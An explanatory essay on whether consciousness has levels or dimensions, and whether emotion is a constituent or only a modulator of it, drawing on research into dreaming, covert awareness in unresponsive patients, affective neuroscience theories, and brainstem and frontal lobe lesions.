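They proposed two groups of dimensions. The first concerns what a person can experience. Someone under sedation, for example, may perceive only fragments of the surroundings. The second concerns what the person can do with an experience, such as report it or act on it, which is close to Block's access consciousness. In 2018 Bayne and Olivia Carter added the example of LSD and psilocybin. These drugs seem to enrich perception and imagery but impair attention and decision-making, so the resulting state is neither simply higher nor lower than ordinary wakefulness.

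Fortier-Davy and Millière reply with a dilemma in *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states*. If the dimensions of consciousness have nothing in common, like wealth, height and blood pressure, then nobody can add them up. Even a state that scored higher on all of them would not be "more conscious", so it makes no difference that LSD raises some scores and lowers others. If the dimensions do have something in common, as happiness, mental health and a sense of meaning are all part of well-being, then a large gain on one can outweigh a small loss on another, and consciousness has an overall level after all.

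A middle position is possible because many ordinary words, such as "healthy", combine several dimensions without a fixed rule for adding them up. A marathon runner is healthier than a man in intensive care however we weigh the aspects of health, but there may be no answer when one person has high cholesterol and another has high blood pressure. Consciousness could be like this. The clinical scale would then correctly put full wakefulness above coma, but it could not rank a dream against mild sedation.

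### What a global state is, and how to choose the dimensions

It is unclear what a global state is, but McKilliam argues that it can't be an experience. Snorkelling over a coral reef feels very different from queuing at a government office, yet a person is awake and alert during both. In a false awakening, people dream that they have woken up, and the dream may feel just like waking life although the global state is different.

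McKilliam therefore says that a global state determines which capacities related to consciousness are working at the time. Someone can have a capacity that isn't working, as when a sleeping man knows how to bake biscuits but can't bake any until he wakes up. A capacity is related to consciousness if we can't say what it is without mentioning consciousness. The capacity to experience colour meets this definition, because describing it means mentioning experience. Breathing only enables consciousness, since we can describe it entirely in terms of muscles and air.

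By this test the ability to feel fear is also related to consciousness. A person who lost it would be in a different global state *because* they had lost it, even if nothing else about their consciousness was reduced. But this doesn't make fear a constituent of consciousness, because people who have never been afraid could still be conscious, just as people who have never seen colours are.

The 2016 paper gave no clear guidelines for choosing the dimensions, as Bayne admits in an interview, *How to study consciousness as a natural phenomenon* (Bayne, Bucci and Koroma, 2019). He advises starting from clear cases of different global states and asking what people in each can do and experience. The 2024 review describes the problem of choosing dimensions as the main weakness of the approach, because there is currently no way to tell a dimension of consciousness from some other mental ability.

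The choice matters for emotion and memory. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, list five dimensions on which species may differ: perceptual richness, evaluative richness, integration at a time, integration across time, and self-consciousness. Evaluative richness covers affect, and integration across time is connected with memory. On this list, an animal with a richer emotional life is by definition more conscious in one respect. On Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's list, emotion is one of many things a creature might experience. We cannot tell from either list whether there could be experience without any affect. The fifth dimension is also in doubt, because Millière, in *Are there degrees of self-consciousness?*, questions the common assumption that people can have more or less self-consciousness.

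### Dreaming

A sleeping person who hardly responds to anything around them may be dreaming of running in terror from a fire. They would do badly on a bedside test, and a scale of wakefulness alone would rank them below a patient in unresponsive wakefulness whose eyes are open.

People dream in non-REM sleep as well as in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. When researchers wake people from non-REM sleep, more than a third of the time they report that they were experiencing something. Most of the cell groups that keep the brain awake are much less active at this stage, so people can evidently have experiences without those cells being as active as usual.

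These reports depend on memory, as the distracted driver's did. Someone who reports nothing may have dreamed and forgotten it. McKilliam describes "white dreams", in which people are sure they were dreaming but can't say what about. They may have forgotten the details, or the dream may have had little or no content. If people rarely invent dreams on waking, the true figure is at least a third.

The claim that emotion raises the level of consciousness is unclear, because "level" can mean either wakefulness or the amount of experience. Fear in a nightmare may wake the dreamer, which raises wakefulness. But the dream may have been as vivid as anything the dreamer experiences on waking, in which case the amount of experience has not increased.

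### Patients who follow commands without moving

In 2006 Owen and colleagues examined a 23-year-old woman who had suffered a severe brain injury five months earlier and was in a state of unresponsive wakefulness. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home while an fMRI scanner tracked blood flow in her brain. Each task produced its own pattern of activity, similar to the pattern in healthy volunteers.

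Researchers call this *cognitive motor dissociation*, and the patients are often said to have covert awareness. A brain might respond to speech automatically, so *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes these patients from others whose brains process language but show no sign of following instructions. The first large study found that about 10% of patients with unresponsive wakefulness could follow commands in a scanner.

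In a much larger study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien and colleagues (2024) tested 353 adults at six centres. They gave patients spoken commands and looked for a response in the brain using fMRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI or EEG. These patients tended to be younger, to have been injured longer ago, and to have had a physical injury such as a blow to the head.

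The other 112 patients could visibly follow commands, so all of them should have passed, but only 43 (38%) did. The tests evidently miss many people who are aware. Using both methods probably helps detect awareness, since 36 of the 60 patients with covert awareness had undergone both kinds of test, compared with only about a third of everyone in the study.

The 25% describes the 241 patients Bodien and colleagues studied, not all unresponsive patients. They were a convenience sample, meaning the patients who were available to the researchers. Some were in a coma, and doctors already considered others minimally conscious because of signs such as following an object with their eyes. *Can she hear me?* gives "up to 1 in 4" as the figure for patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, but a study of such a mixed group doesn't establish that.

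Someone who believes in levels of consciousness can accept all this, because the patients may have had a fairly high level all along that the bedside test failed to detect. Covert awareness is better evidence against measuring consciousness by behaviour than against the idea of a level. Still, a single score would leave out what is most important about these patients, which is that they can understand and carry out an instruction but can't move. A positive scan also has limits. If a woman imagines tennis on request, she has understood the request and kept it in mind, but the scan doesn't show whether she is frightened, bored or in pain.

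### What damage and loss can prove

Neuroscientists distinguish the brain activity behind a particular experience from the brain activity behind being conscious at all. The neural basis of seeing a face, for example, consists of neurons that are active whenever a person sees, imagines or dreams of a face, and inactive otherwise. Stimulating them should make the person see a face that isn't there, and blocking them should stop the person from seeing a real one. The neural basis of being conscious at all supports experience whatever it is about. One common definition of it is the combined neural bases of all possible particular experiences.

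Enabling conditions are different again, and neuroscientists call them *background conditions*. They include glucose, oxygen and the chemical signals that keep the cortex excitable.

Under the "added together" definition, the neurons behind the driver's startle are part of the neural basis of consciousness, because being startled is one possible experience. So a researcher could find emotion circuits in that neural basis without showing that every experience includes emotion.

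An experiment's design determines whether it can separate a part of consciousness from something that changes its level. If researchers compare moments when people see a face with moments when they miss it, the people are awake throughout, so the background conditions cancel out. Comparing waking with dreamless sleep is less informative, because arousal and attention change along with consciousness. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by waking people repeatedly from the same stage of sleep and comparing the times they were dreaming with the times they were not.

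Brain damage raises the same difficulty. If damage to a structure abolishes consciousness, the structure might be part of consciousness, or it might only enable it, as the heart does. Damage to the upper brainstem typically causes coma, but this alone doesn't show whether experience arises there or whether the brainstem only keeps the cortex working.

One test is whether something else could do the structure's job. People with artificial hearts have experiences, so the heart is an enabling condition, needed only for what it supplies. If the cortex could support experience with some other source of stimulation, the brainstem would be an enabling condition too. A second test is whether small changes to a structure alter what people experience in specific ways. This test is weaker, because pressing on a closed eye produces flashes of light, and few people would conclude that visual experience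 happens in the eyeball.

The opposite finding, that consciousness remains after a structure is lost, proves that the structure was not necessary for consciousness, though it may still have contributed. Similarly, a person who loses one eye can still see, although they used both eyes to see before.

People can also easily confuse losing a brain structure with losing an ability. If a patient loses both amygdalas and remains conscious, then consciousness does not require the amygdala. It might still require emotion, since other parts of the brain may produce feelings. To rule that out, we would have to know that the patient was conscious but no longer felt anything as good or bad, including pain, hunger and comfort.

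Timing also matters, especially for learning. An adult who stops forming new memories has already been learning for decades. If that person is conscious, consciousness can continue without new memories, but it might never have developed without the earlier learning.

The table lists each claim's predictions. "Episodic memory" means memory for events in one's own life, and "self-awareness" here means the implicit kind that Sartre and Zahavi describe.

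| | If it is a constituent | If it is only a modulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Emotion** | Every experience feels at least slightly good or bad. A person with no affect would have no experience. | A person with no affect could still see and hear. Emotion makes some experiences stronger or more likely. |
| **Learning** | Experience stops whenever all learning stops. | Experience continues when learning stops. Past learning affects what people notice. |
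| **Episodic memory** | A person who can neither form nor recall memories of events has no experience. | Such a person still has experiences, but they are less connected with the past. |
| **Self-awareness** | Nobody ever has an experience without it, so reports to the contrary are mistaken or describe the loss of something else. | Some experiences occur without it. When it is present, it changes what they are like. |

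## Theories that start from feeling and theories that start from thought

Several neuroscientists come close to saying that affect is part of what consciousness is. They think consciousness began with feelings such as hunger and pain, which depend on evolutionarily old structures deep in the brain. In their view, sights and thoughts are conscious only because they are connected to feeling. Their opponents think people become conscious of emotions the same way they become conscious of anything else, through the cortex.

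The two kinds of theory would disagree about what the driver feels when the horn startles her and, a moment later, her heart is pounding. According to theories that start from feeling, activity deep in her brain already feels bad, whether or not she has any thought about it. According to theories that start from thought, that activity is unconscious, and she feels nothing until her cortex represents what is happening to her.

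### Panksepp's emotional systems

Panksepp spent nearly fifty years mapping the circuits beneath the cortex that produce emotional behaviour in mammals, by damaging them, stimulating them with electrodes and altering their chemistry with drugs. White (2026), in *Affect before diagnosis*, defends Panksepp's conclusions and describes the seven systems he distinguished. Panksepp wrote their names in capitals to separate them from the everyday words. SEEKING makes an animal explore and forage before it knows what it will find. LUST leads to mating, CARE ties parents to their young, and PLAY produces the rough-and-tumble in which young animals learn one another's limits. FEAR makes an animal flee, and RAGE comes on when something blocks its way. PANIC/GRIEF is the distress of an animal separated from those it depends on.

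Panksepp thought that these systems produce feelings as well as behaviour. His main reason was that animals will repeatedly stimulate the circuits for positive emotions when they can, and will immediately switch off stimulation of the negative ones.

Panksepp and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms describe the emotional systems as the primary level of the mind, with learning as the secondary level and thought as the tertiary level (Solms and Panksepp, 2012, *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*). A dog that yelps at a bee sting is responding at the primary level. If it avoids the flower bed the next day, it has learned something, which is secondary. It probably can't worry about bees at night, which would require tertiary thought. Solms and Panksepp hold that a creature can feel happy or sad without being able to recognise that it does, so the primary level requires no reflective self-consciousness.

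Their theory is clearer about how consciousness began than about what every experience contains. They suggest that perceptions were at first affective, and they call the emotional networks the "sentient scaffolding" for perception and thought. Scaffolding is removed once a building is finished, so this description leaves open the possibility that seeing a blue wall, for example, evolved from affect but no longer contains any.

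### Damasio's feelings of the body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio starts from simpler feelings, such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being. These *homeostatic feelings* reflect how well the body is keeping its temperature, oxygen, blood sugar and so on within the limits an animal can survive, a process called *homeostasis*. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, which sets out Damasio's view, calls these feelings the "inaugural events" of consciousness.

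In the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio says he thinks consciousness comes from something much humbler than the cortex. Signals from the heart, lungs and gut travel along the vagus nerve and the spinal cord to the brainstem, which maps the condition of the body. He recalls that his friend Francis Crick used to tell him that consciousness is our most distinguished ability and so must come from the most distinguished part of the brain, the cortex.

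The nervous system also acts on the organs in turn. *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of Damasio's book of the same name, explains that he therefore regards feelings as hybrids of the mental and the physical. Feeling breathless is part of a loop that changes the breathing, whereas seeing a cyclist does nothing to the cyclist. Feelings of emotion are more complicated. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* treats the fear of a predator as a pattern of several bodily changes, including a faster heartbeat and a greater demand for energy.

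Damasio thinks a creature also knows that it exists through its homeostatic feelings. He says in the interview that someone with brainstem damage could have a mind, but it would not belong to any body or person. On this view, affect is part of consciousness, because sights and sounds are conscious only if they belong to someone, and bodily feeling makes them belong to someone. Zahavi also thinks that every experience belongs to someone, but his arguments don't require this ownership to consist of anything like hunger or well-being.

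Damasio's confidence comes partly from patients he and his colleagues investigated. He says that all those who had completely lost consciousness had brainstem damage. This fits his theory, but it would also be true if the brainstem were only an enabling condition for consciousness.

### Solms and Friston on competing needs

Solms and the neuroscientist Karl Friston base their account of what feelings do on the fact that an animal must keep many bodily variables within a certain range. A person's core temperature, for example, should stay between 36.5 and 37.5 °C. In *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (2018), they propose that moving away from such a range feels bad, moving back towards it feels good, and the feeling stops once the variable is within it.

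Most regulation involves no feeling. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, gives the example of blood pressure, and does not believe thermostats are conscious. He thinks an animal feels a need only when its automatic responses are not enough and it has to choose what to do in a situation it can't predict. People rarely notice their breathing, but in a burning building ordinary breathing no longer supplies enough oxygen. They feel that they are suffocating, and as they try different ways out, they can judge whether they are succeeding by whether the feeling gets better or worse.

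Needs also compete. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a lecturer whose bladder fills throughout a long talk but who feels the need to urinate only at the end, when there is a chance to go. If the need becomes too urgent, the feeling intrudes sooner.

They argue that an animal can't deal with its needs by adding them up. Suppose someone in the burning building scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation, which makes 16 out of 20 for "total need". She could lower the total by moving away from the flames, and still suffocate. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which a forager faces the same problem. It needs food, water and oxygen, but has to go underwater to drink. It loses two levels of oxygen with each step underwater and regains only one with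 each step on land. Whether it should drink depends on all its needs at that moment.

Solms and Friston express this in the mathematics of prediction. They treat the brain as having a model of the body and the world that generates predictions about incoming signals. Their account uses three quantities:

- *Prediction error* (*e*) is the difference between the signal that arrives and the signal the model predicted. For a bodily need, the prediction is that the body is where it should be, so the error shows how far off it is.
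- *Precision* (*ω*) is how reliable the brain takes an error to be. An error with high precision has a large effect on what the animal perceives and does.
- *Free energy* (*F*) measures how badly the model's predictions fit, taking precision into account. In their simplified version, *F* = ½(*ωe*² − log *ω*).

Suppose a woman is walking home on a hot day, equally thirsty and tired. There is a café ahead but nowhere to sit before it, so her brain gives the thirst signal more precision. Each signal's pull on action is its precision multiplied by its error. The numbers here are invented.

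| Need | Error | Precision | Pull on action | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Fatigue | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.19 |

Both needs are equally far from their targets, but thirst has four times the weight of fatigue, so she walks on to the café. According to the theory, she feels thirsty and hardly notices her legs. As she drinks, the error for thirst falls towards zero, its free energy falls with it, and she feels relief. When she then sees a chair, the precision of the fatigue signal rises, and she suddenly feels exhausted.

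She can reduce free energy in three ways. She can act, as she does by drinking. She can change the prediction, which is how Solms and Friston understand perception. Or her brain can adjust the precision, and they identify consciousness with this process. They call it "felt uncertainty" because precision rises when things turn out as expected and falls when they don't.

In the simplified equation, free energy is lowest when precision equals 1/*e*². If the woman found no water and her error stayed at 2, the precision of her thirst signal would therefore drift down from 1 to 0.25. The signal's free energy would fall from 2 to 1.19 even though she had drunk nothing, and thirst would have much less influence on her behavior. Lowering a signal's precision makes sense when the signal is unreliable, but it is dangerous when the signal is thirst. Solms says that an organism can't override its beliefs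 about vital needs, and that every signal and action has its own precision. She might then be very sure that she is thirsty and very unsure where to find water. That answer is reasonable, but it means that something outside the short equation decides which need comes first.

It is unclear whether this theory treats affect as part of conscious experience or only as a condition that enables it. Solms writes that consciousness itself is affective, and Solms and Friston say that mental images become conscious only when they are felt. But they also deny that seeing is a kind of affect, and Solms and colleagues call affect a "prerequisite" for conscious perception, which could mean that it is only an enabling condition. Most of what Solms has written fits the view that affect is part of conscious experience.

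Solms and colleagues conclude that an artificial agent built on these principles may plausibly be said to feel something. According to Nautilus, Damasio is among those who think consciousness requires a body.

### LeDoux and Brown: fear as a thought about oneself

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux is known for his research on how the amygdala responds to threats. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, argues that the circuit around the amygdala, which many people call a fear circuit, is a "defensive survival circuit" that detects danger and prepares the body to deal with it. He thinks the cortex produces fear.

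LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, combine this idea with a version of the higher-order theory. Suppose a walker comes across a snake. In their account:

1. The visual cortex represents the snake. Meanwhile the circuit around the amygdala sets off a defensive reaction and speeds up the heart. All of this is unconscious.
2. A network in the prefrontal, parietal and insular cortex combines the sight of the snake with memories, such as the fact that snakes can bite. The result is still unconscious.
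3. The same network forms a further representation of that result. The walker is now conscious that there is a dangerous snake on the path.
4. If the network also includes what the walker knows about herself, she is conscious that *she* is in danger.
5. Signals from the amygdala, the body and the brain's arousal systems affect this processing, so she feels afraid and doesn't just know that she is in danger.

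Someone who knows that she is looking at a pencil may reach the fourth step without the fifth, and so feel no emotion. In this theory, affect is therefore not part of what makes an experience conscious, because the same network can produce a conscious experience without it. LeDoux and Brown treat the amygdala as a modulator and predict that damage to it will weaken fear but not abolish it.

LeDoux and Brown argue that every emotion includes awareness of oneself: "no you, no emotion". People are upset when a friend suffers, they say, because the friend is in a sense part of them. But LeDoux and Brown don't think that all experience requires this much self-awareness. At the third step, someone can be conscious of a snake without being conscious of herself.

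They also depart from Rosenthal in holding that an experience consists in representing an earlier representation, which need not come from the senses. They cite a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with severe damage to the visual cortex have vivid visual hallucinations. These people seem to have rich experiences even though they have little or no visual representation for a higher-order thought to be about.

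*The Affective Core of the Self*, a commentary sympathetic to Panksepp, objects that LeDoux and Brown go too far in requiring an abstract idea of oneself, because approaching or avoiding something may need only an implicit sense of self. The objection is stronger for some feelings than for others: being afraid of what a doctor will find seems to involve thinking about oneself, but having toothache does not. LeDoux and Brown base their case on fear and allow that their conclusions may not apply equally well to every emotion. Damasio and Solms base theirs largely on feelings such as hunger, thirst and suffocation. Fear could therefore depend on the cortex in the way LeDoux and Brown describe even if thirst does not.

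### Barrett's constructed emotions

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett also denies that people are born with ready-made circuits for felt emotions. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* describes her theory of constructed emotion, in which emotions arise when the brain uses concepts learned from experience and from other people to make sense of sensations from the body and the world.

Emotions are built from *core affect*, the mental representation of bodily changes. Core affect is often pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated, but it is not yet fear or anger. The driver's core affect after the horn sounds might be unpleasant and agitated. She is frightened if her brain interprets this through the concept of fear, and furious with the man behind her if it uses the concept of anger. If she attributes her racing heart to the coffee she drank, she may have no particular emotion. *The Role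 of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization* adds that attention and putting the emotion into words may also play a part.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out an objection from Edmund Rolls, who defines emotions as states produced by rewards and punishments. These states give an animal goals, such as getting food or escaping pain, and Rolls complains that Barrett's theory isn't built on them. Barrett could reply that regulating the body already gives an animal goals. She would find it harder to explain why so many mammals respond to a predator in similar ways if fear depends on learned concepts. Her best answer is LeDoux's, that animals inherit the response but not the feeling of fear.

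Barrett doesn't fit neatly on either side. In her theory, people can be conscious without having any emotion they could name, so emotions such as fear are not constituents of consciousness, though core affect may be. Solms and colleagues list her among the scientists who regard affect as the most basic form of consciousness. Tucker, Luu and Friston (2025), in *The Criticality of Consciousness*, describe a proposal by Chanes and Barrett that consciousness arises when the limbic system, a group of structures involved in motivation and memory, integrates activity across the cortex.

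### Two theories without a special place for emotion

Tucker and colleagues also outline two of the best-known theories of consciousness. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, information becomes conscious when activity across wide frontal and parietal networks suddenly becomes coordinated, which makes the information available to many parts of the brain. An emotion would become conscious in the same way as the sight of a pencil. *Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is roughly the information in a whole system that its separate parts do not contain. A feeling would be one form of this information. Neither basic idea implies that every experience includes affect.

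### Whether we can ask why feelings are felt

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers asked why the brain's processing of information comes with any experience at all. He called this the "hard problem" of consciousness. Solms thinks that it is a fair question about vision but a "perverse" one about feeling. His argument is roughly:

1. Vision can occur unconsciously, so explaining what vision does leaves open why people consciously see.
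2. There can't be a feeling that nobody feels.
3. So once we have explained what feeling does, we can't go on to ask why it is conscious.

The second premise is true by definition if "feeling" means something that someone feels. Conscious sight can't be unconscious either, but that doesn't explain vision. Solms needs to show that the job he assigns to feeling, registering needs and choosing between them, can't be done unconsciously. He admits that it conceivably could, but replies that animals could also conceivably move around without legs, and many still use them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because muscles and joints explain how legs move an animal, but nobody can yet explain why adjusting the precision of a signal would feel like thirst.

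Solms and colleagues try to close this gap by arguing that needs must differ in quality because an animal has to keep them apart. But keeping needs apart requires separate records, which may or may not come with feelings. A nurse's chart, for example, keeps temperature and weight in separate columns, and nobody thinks this gives the chart feelings.

They have a better argument, based on an old puzzle about colour. If a person's experiences of red and green had been swapped from birth, she might behave like everyone else. If her pleasure and pain had been swapped, she would presumably seek out injuries and avoid food, and would not live long. So the way a feeling feels seems more closely tied to its effect on behaviour than the way a colour looks is. But Solms and colleagues concede that this shows only what affect must be like *if* it is conscious. Even a proof that affect is always conscious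 would not show that it is a constituent of consciousness, because there could still be experiences without it.

### Emotional behaviour without felt emotion

LeDoux and Brown argue that the circuits behind emotional behaviour work unconsciously. People's reports of how afraid they are correlate poorly with their bodily reactions, though the two should match closely if one circuit produced both. When experimenters show people a threatening picture but prevent them from consciously seeing it, the amygdala and the body respond, yet the people report no fear, even when asked to examine their feelings carefully. Patients with blindsight respond similarly to threats in the part of the visual field where they see nothing. Damage to the amygdala disrupts bodily responses to threats but does not prevent people from feeling fear.

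This is good evidence that activity in the amygdala is not the same as fear. It is weaker evidence against Solms, who thinks feelings arise mainly in the upper brainstem, including the periaqueductal gray, so he can accept that the amygdala often works unconsciously.

The evidence also depends on what people say. *The hatching of consciousness*, a book review, notes that LeDoux treats verbal report as the gold standard for deciding whether someone consciously experienced something. Solms and Panksepp think that people can have feelings they don't recognise, so someone shown a hidden picture of a snake might feel a moment of fear without reporting it. LeDoux and Brown object that such feelings would be very hard to verify or rule out. That is a good reason not to base a theory on them, but it doesn't show that the feelings don't exist.

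Pseudobulbar affect, a neurological condition, provides evidence that depends less on hidden pictures. It follows damage to the pathways the cortex uses to restrain emotional expression. Patients burst into tears or laughter over trivial things, and White notes that someone may laugh uncontrollably while angry and frustrated. White takes this as evidence that affect arises below the cortex. But if the patient isn't amused, the laughter shows that circuits below the cortex can produce it without the feeling that normally goes with it.

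White also mentions seizures that make people laugh and that begin in the hypothalamus, a small structure beneath the thalamus that helps regulate the body. Patients occasionally say they feel real mirth. Circuits below the cortex can evidently trigger the feeling as well as the laughter, but these patients still have a cortex, and the mirth might depend on signals reaching it.

Lundh (2026), in *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, observes that LeDoux describes much the same signals between the organs and the brain as Damasio does, but without words such as "hunger" and "thirst". Lundh thinks LeDoux avoids these words because he doubts that we can know what an animal feels. LeDoux and Damasio disagree less about the anatomy than about what would count as evidence of a feeling.

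### Experiences that seem neutral

Many experiences don't seem to feel good or bad. Someone who glances at a grey filing cabinet or hears a single note on a piano may notice no feeling about it. If some of these experiences really contain no affect, then affect is not a constituent of consciousness.

Solms and colleagues doubt that such experiences exist. They point out that an image that stays fixed relative to the eye, and so is perfectly predictable, quickly fades from view. They take this to suggest that conscious perception, like affect, depends on felt uncertainty. But cells in the visual system respond less and less to an unchanging stimulus, which could explain the fading without any feeling. Uncertainty also differs from affect, since a person can be unsure whether a distant shape is a bush or a shed without caring which it is.

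A more promising answer is that people always have a background feeling but seldom notice it. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* describes a "continuous fabric of feeling", which includes faint feelings of breathing and body temperature. The sight of the filing cabinet may be neutral, but the person looking at it also feels slightly tired or comfortable. Even LeDoux now accepts something similar. His *What the functions of consciousness are* (2025) describes tacit feelings of rightness and familiarity that are always present and let people know that their bodies and mental states are their own. He thinks these feelings depend on cortex near the midline of the brain, whereas Panksepp thought circuits below the cortex were enough.

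The background answer fits awkwardly with the theories it is meant to defend. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* says that homeostatic feelings arise when the body departs significantly from balance, and Solms and Friston say that affect stops when a need reaches its target. A person with no pressing need should then feel nothing, and if affect is a constituent of consciousness, she should have no experience at all. Solms replies that no living body ever reaches perfect balance, because something is always changing. But he also holds that the body corrects many imbalances without our feeling them, so constant imbalance does not guarantee constant feeling.

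It is also doubtful that everything in the background is affect. Core affect can be neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the same is true of the sense that one's body is one's own. Introspection can't easily settle the matter, because checking for a background feeling may produce one. Even if a person always had some faint feeling, it might only accompany her other experiences, as her heartbeat does.

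## What survives damage to the brainstem, the cortex and the emotional brain

Panksepp, Damasio and Solms think feelings arise in the upper brainstem, while LeDoux thinks they depend on the cortex. Strokes, infections, operations and faults in a baby's development sometimes destroy one of these structures and spare the other, so researchers can study which functions remain.

A small injury to the brainstem can put someone in a coma, while people can lose large parts of the cortex and still hold a conversation. These findings seem to favour the brainstem as the source of consciousness, but coma would also follow if the brainstem only kept the cortex working. Researchers also have to judge by behaviour whether patients or animals that can't speak are aware of anything.

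### Small injuries that cause coma

Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, studied MRI scans of 47 patients with brainstem strokes, nine of whom had been in a coma. To work out which groups of cells each stroke had damaged, they copied the outline of each injury onto detailed images of another person's brainstem, which they later sliced and examined.

Coma depended on damage to the *tegmentum*, the core of the brainstem, which contains the reticular activating system. The stroke had missed the tegmentum in 29 of the patients without coma, and had damaged only a very small part of it, on one side, in the other nine. Most of the coma patients had damage on both sides. In four of them the damage lay entirely within the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, so a person can fall into a coma with an undamaged midbrain.

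Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, narrowed the area further. They compared 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma with 24 that had not, and found one small region, towards the back and side of the upper pons, where damage was significantly more common in the coma group.

According to Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022), in *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, the upper brainstem is the only place in the nervous system where a single small injury can cause coma. They doubt the common view that damage to the thalamus can also cause coma. When patients lost consciousness after a "thalamic" injury, the damage also reached the midbrain and pons. Cats that had lost almost the whole thalamus were awake and moving within three days.

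Nobody knows which cells in the coma region are important. One candidate is the parabrachial nucleus, which lies in or next to the region, but experimenters studying taste and breathing have often destroyed this nucleus on both sides in animals without reporting coma. Perhaps no single group of cells is essential. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* attributes coma to combined damage across the arousal network.

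Researchers can test whether the brainstem is only an enabling condition by seeing whether the rest of the brain can function without it. Grady and colleagues describe experiments in which the physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the midbrain of cats, separating the forebrain from everything below. The cortex then produced large, slow waves like those of sleep. Cats that he cut between the brain and the spinal cord still slept and woke normally. But later researchers found that some animals with midbrain cuts regained wakeful brain rhythms over the next month, and people who survive strokes in the coma region can recover in a similar way.

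This suggests that the region enables consciousness and that other structures can eventually take over its function. It isn't proof, because a cut through the midbrain leaves some brainstem tissue attached to the forebrain, and a wakeful rhythm in a cat's cortex doesn't show that the cat is experiencing anything.

Fischer and colleagues also used brain scans of healthy people to find parts of the cortex that are active in step with the coma region. They found two, one at the front of the insula and one in the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere towards the front. This result calls for caution because van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, found that a closely related method points to the insula and the anterior cingulate for many unrelated conditions, and even for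 injuries placed in the brain at random.

In *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), users of the method say that the right statistical tests can pick out what is specific to each condition. Fischer and colleagues also have some separate support, since they found that the connection between the two areas was disrupted in patients with disorders of consciousness. The location of the coma region doesn't depend on the disputed step.

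### Damage to the periaqueductal gray

An animal that stayed awake but felt nothing after a brainstem injury that left its cortex intact would be better evidence that the brainstem produces feelings. In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) think damage to the periaqueductal gray has this effect. In their view, the reticular activating system keeps an animal awake and the periaqueductal gray makes being awake feel good or bad.

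In old experiments, extensive damage to both sides of the periaqueductal gray abolished nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness in several species of mammal, and a few human cases had the same outcome. More limited damage leaves an animal awake but without emotional expression, which one group of researchers called an "affective blank stare". Sal-Sarria and colleagues equate this state with unresponsive wakefulness.

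Damage to the periaqueductal gray is hard to interpret because this structure also controls how animals express emotion. Stimulating one part of it makes an animal cry out or flee, and stimulating another makes it freeze. An animal that has lost these responses would stare blankly whether or not it still felt anything. The structure is also small and closely connected with the arousal system, so extensive damage could easily disrupt both. A patient with this kind of damage might even be able to imagine playing tennis on request, as some apparently unresponsive patients can.

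Damage to parts of the periaqueductal gray can blunt emotion, but it can also lead to chronic pain and panic disorder. These increases in feeling suggest that regulating feelings is at least part of the structure's role. If it only produced them, we would expect damage to reduce them.

### How much of the cortex a person can lose

In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurologist Herbert Jasper questioned hundreds of patients about their experiences after stimulating or removing parts of their brains (Coppola, 2023, *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*). They found that removing even large areas of cortex interfered surprisingly little with consciousness. They concluded that the brainstem brings together information from the whole brain, which would explain how so much separate processing can lead to a single action.

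Surgery and accidents have since provided more cases, especially of frontal lobe damage. *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back...?* (Boly, Massimini and colleagues, 2017) describes the three adults in the table, and Coppola describes the child.

| Patient | Damage | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Surgeons removed most of both frontal lobes. | He toured a neurological institute with a small party that included two neurologists. More than an hour passed before anyone noticed anything unusual, and then only because someone pointed him out. |
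| Patient K.M. | Surgeons removed nearly all of the prefrontal cortex on both sides to treat epilepsy. | His IQ went up. |
| A young man | He fell on an iron spike, which went through both frontal lobes. | He married, brought up two children and had a professional life. |
| A child, G.C. | The frontal lobes had almost entirely failed to develop. | At eight, G.C. had trouble with attention and abstract thinking, but fairly normal emotion, language and memory. |

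These cases count against any theory that makes consciousness depend on the prefrontal cortex. They would be stronger evidence if the patients had lost all of it, and some researchers dispute that Patient A did. LeDoux and Brown can also point out that their network includes parietal and insular cortex. Still, the prefrontal cortex seems more likely to modulate consciousness than to be part of what produces it. In a study of 15 people with frontal damage, the patients could still see pictures that were shown very briefly and then masked by another image, but they found them harder to detect than healthy people did.

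No comparable set of cases exists for the back of the cortex, because broad damage to it on both sides is extremely rare. Smaller injuries there take away particular kinds of experience. Depending on the site, a person may be unable to recognise faces, tell colours apart, or see more than one object at a time. Boly and colleagues therefore think the contents of experience depend mainly on the posterior cortex.

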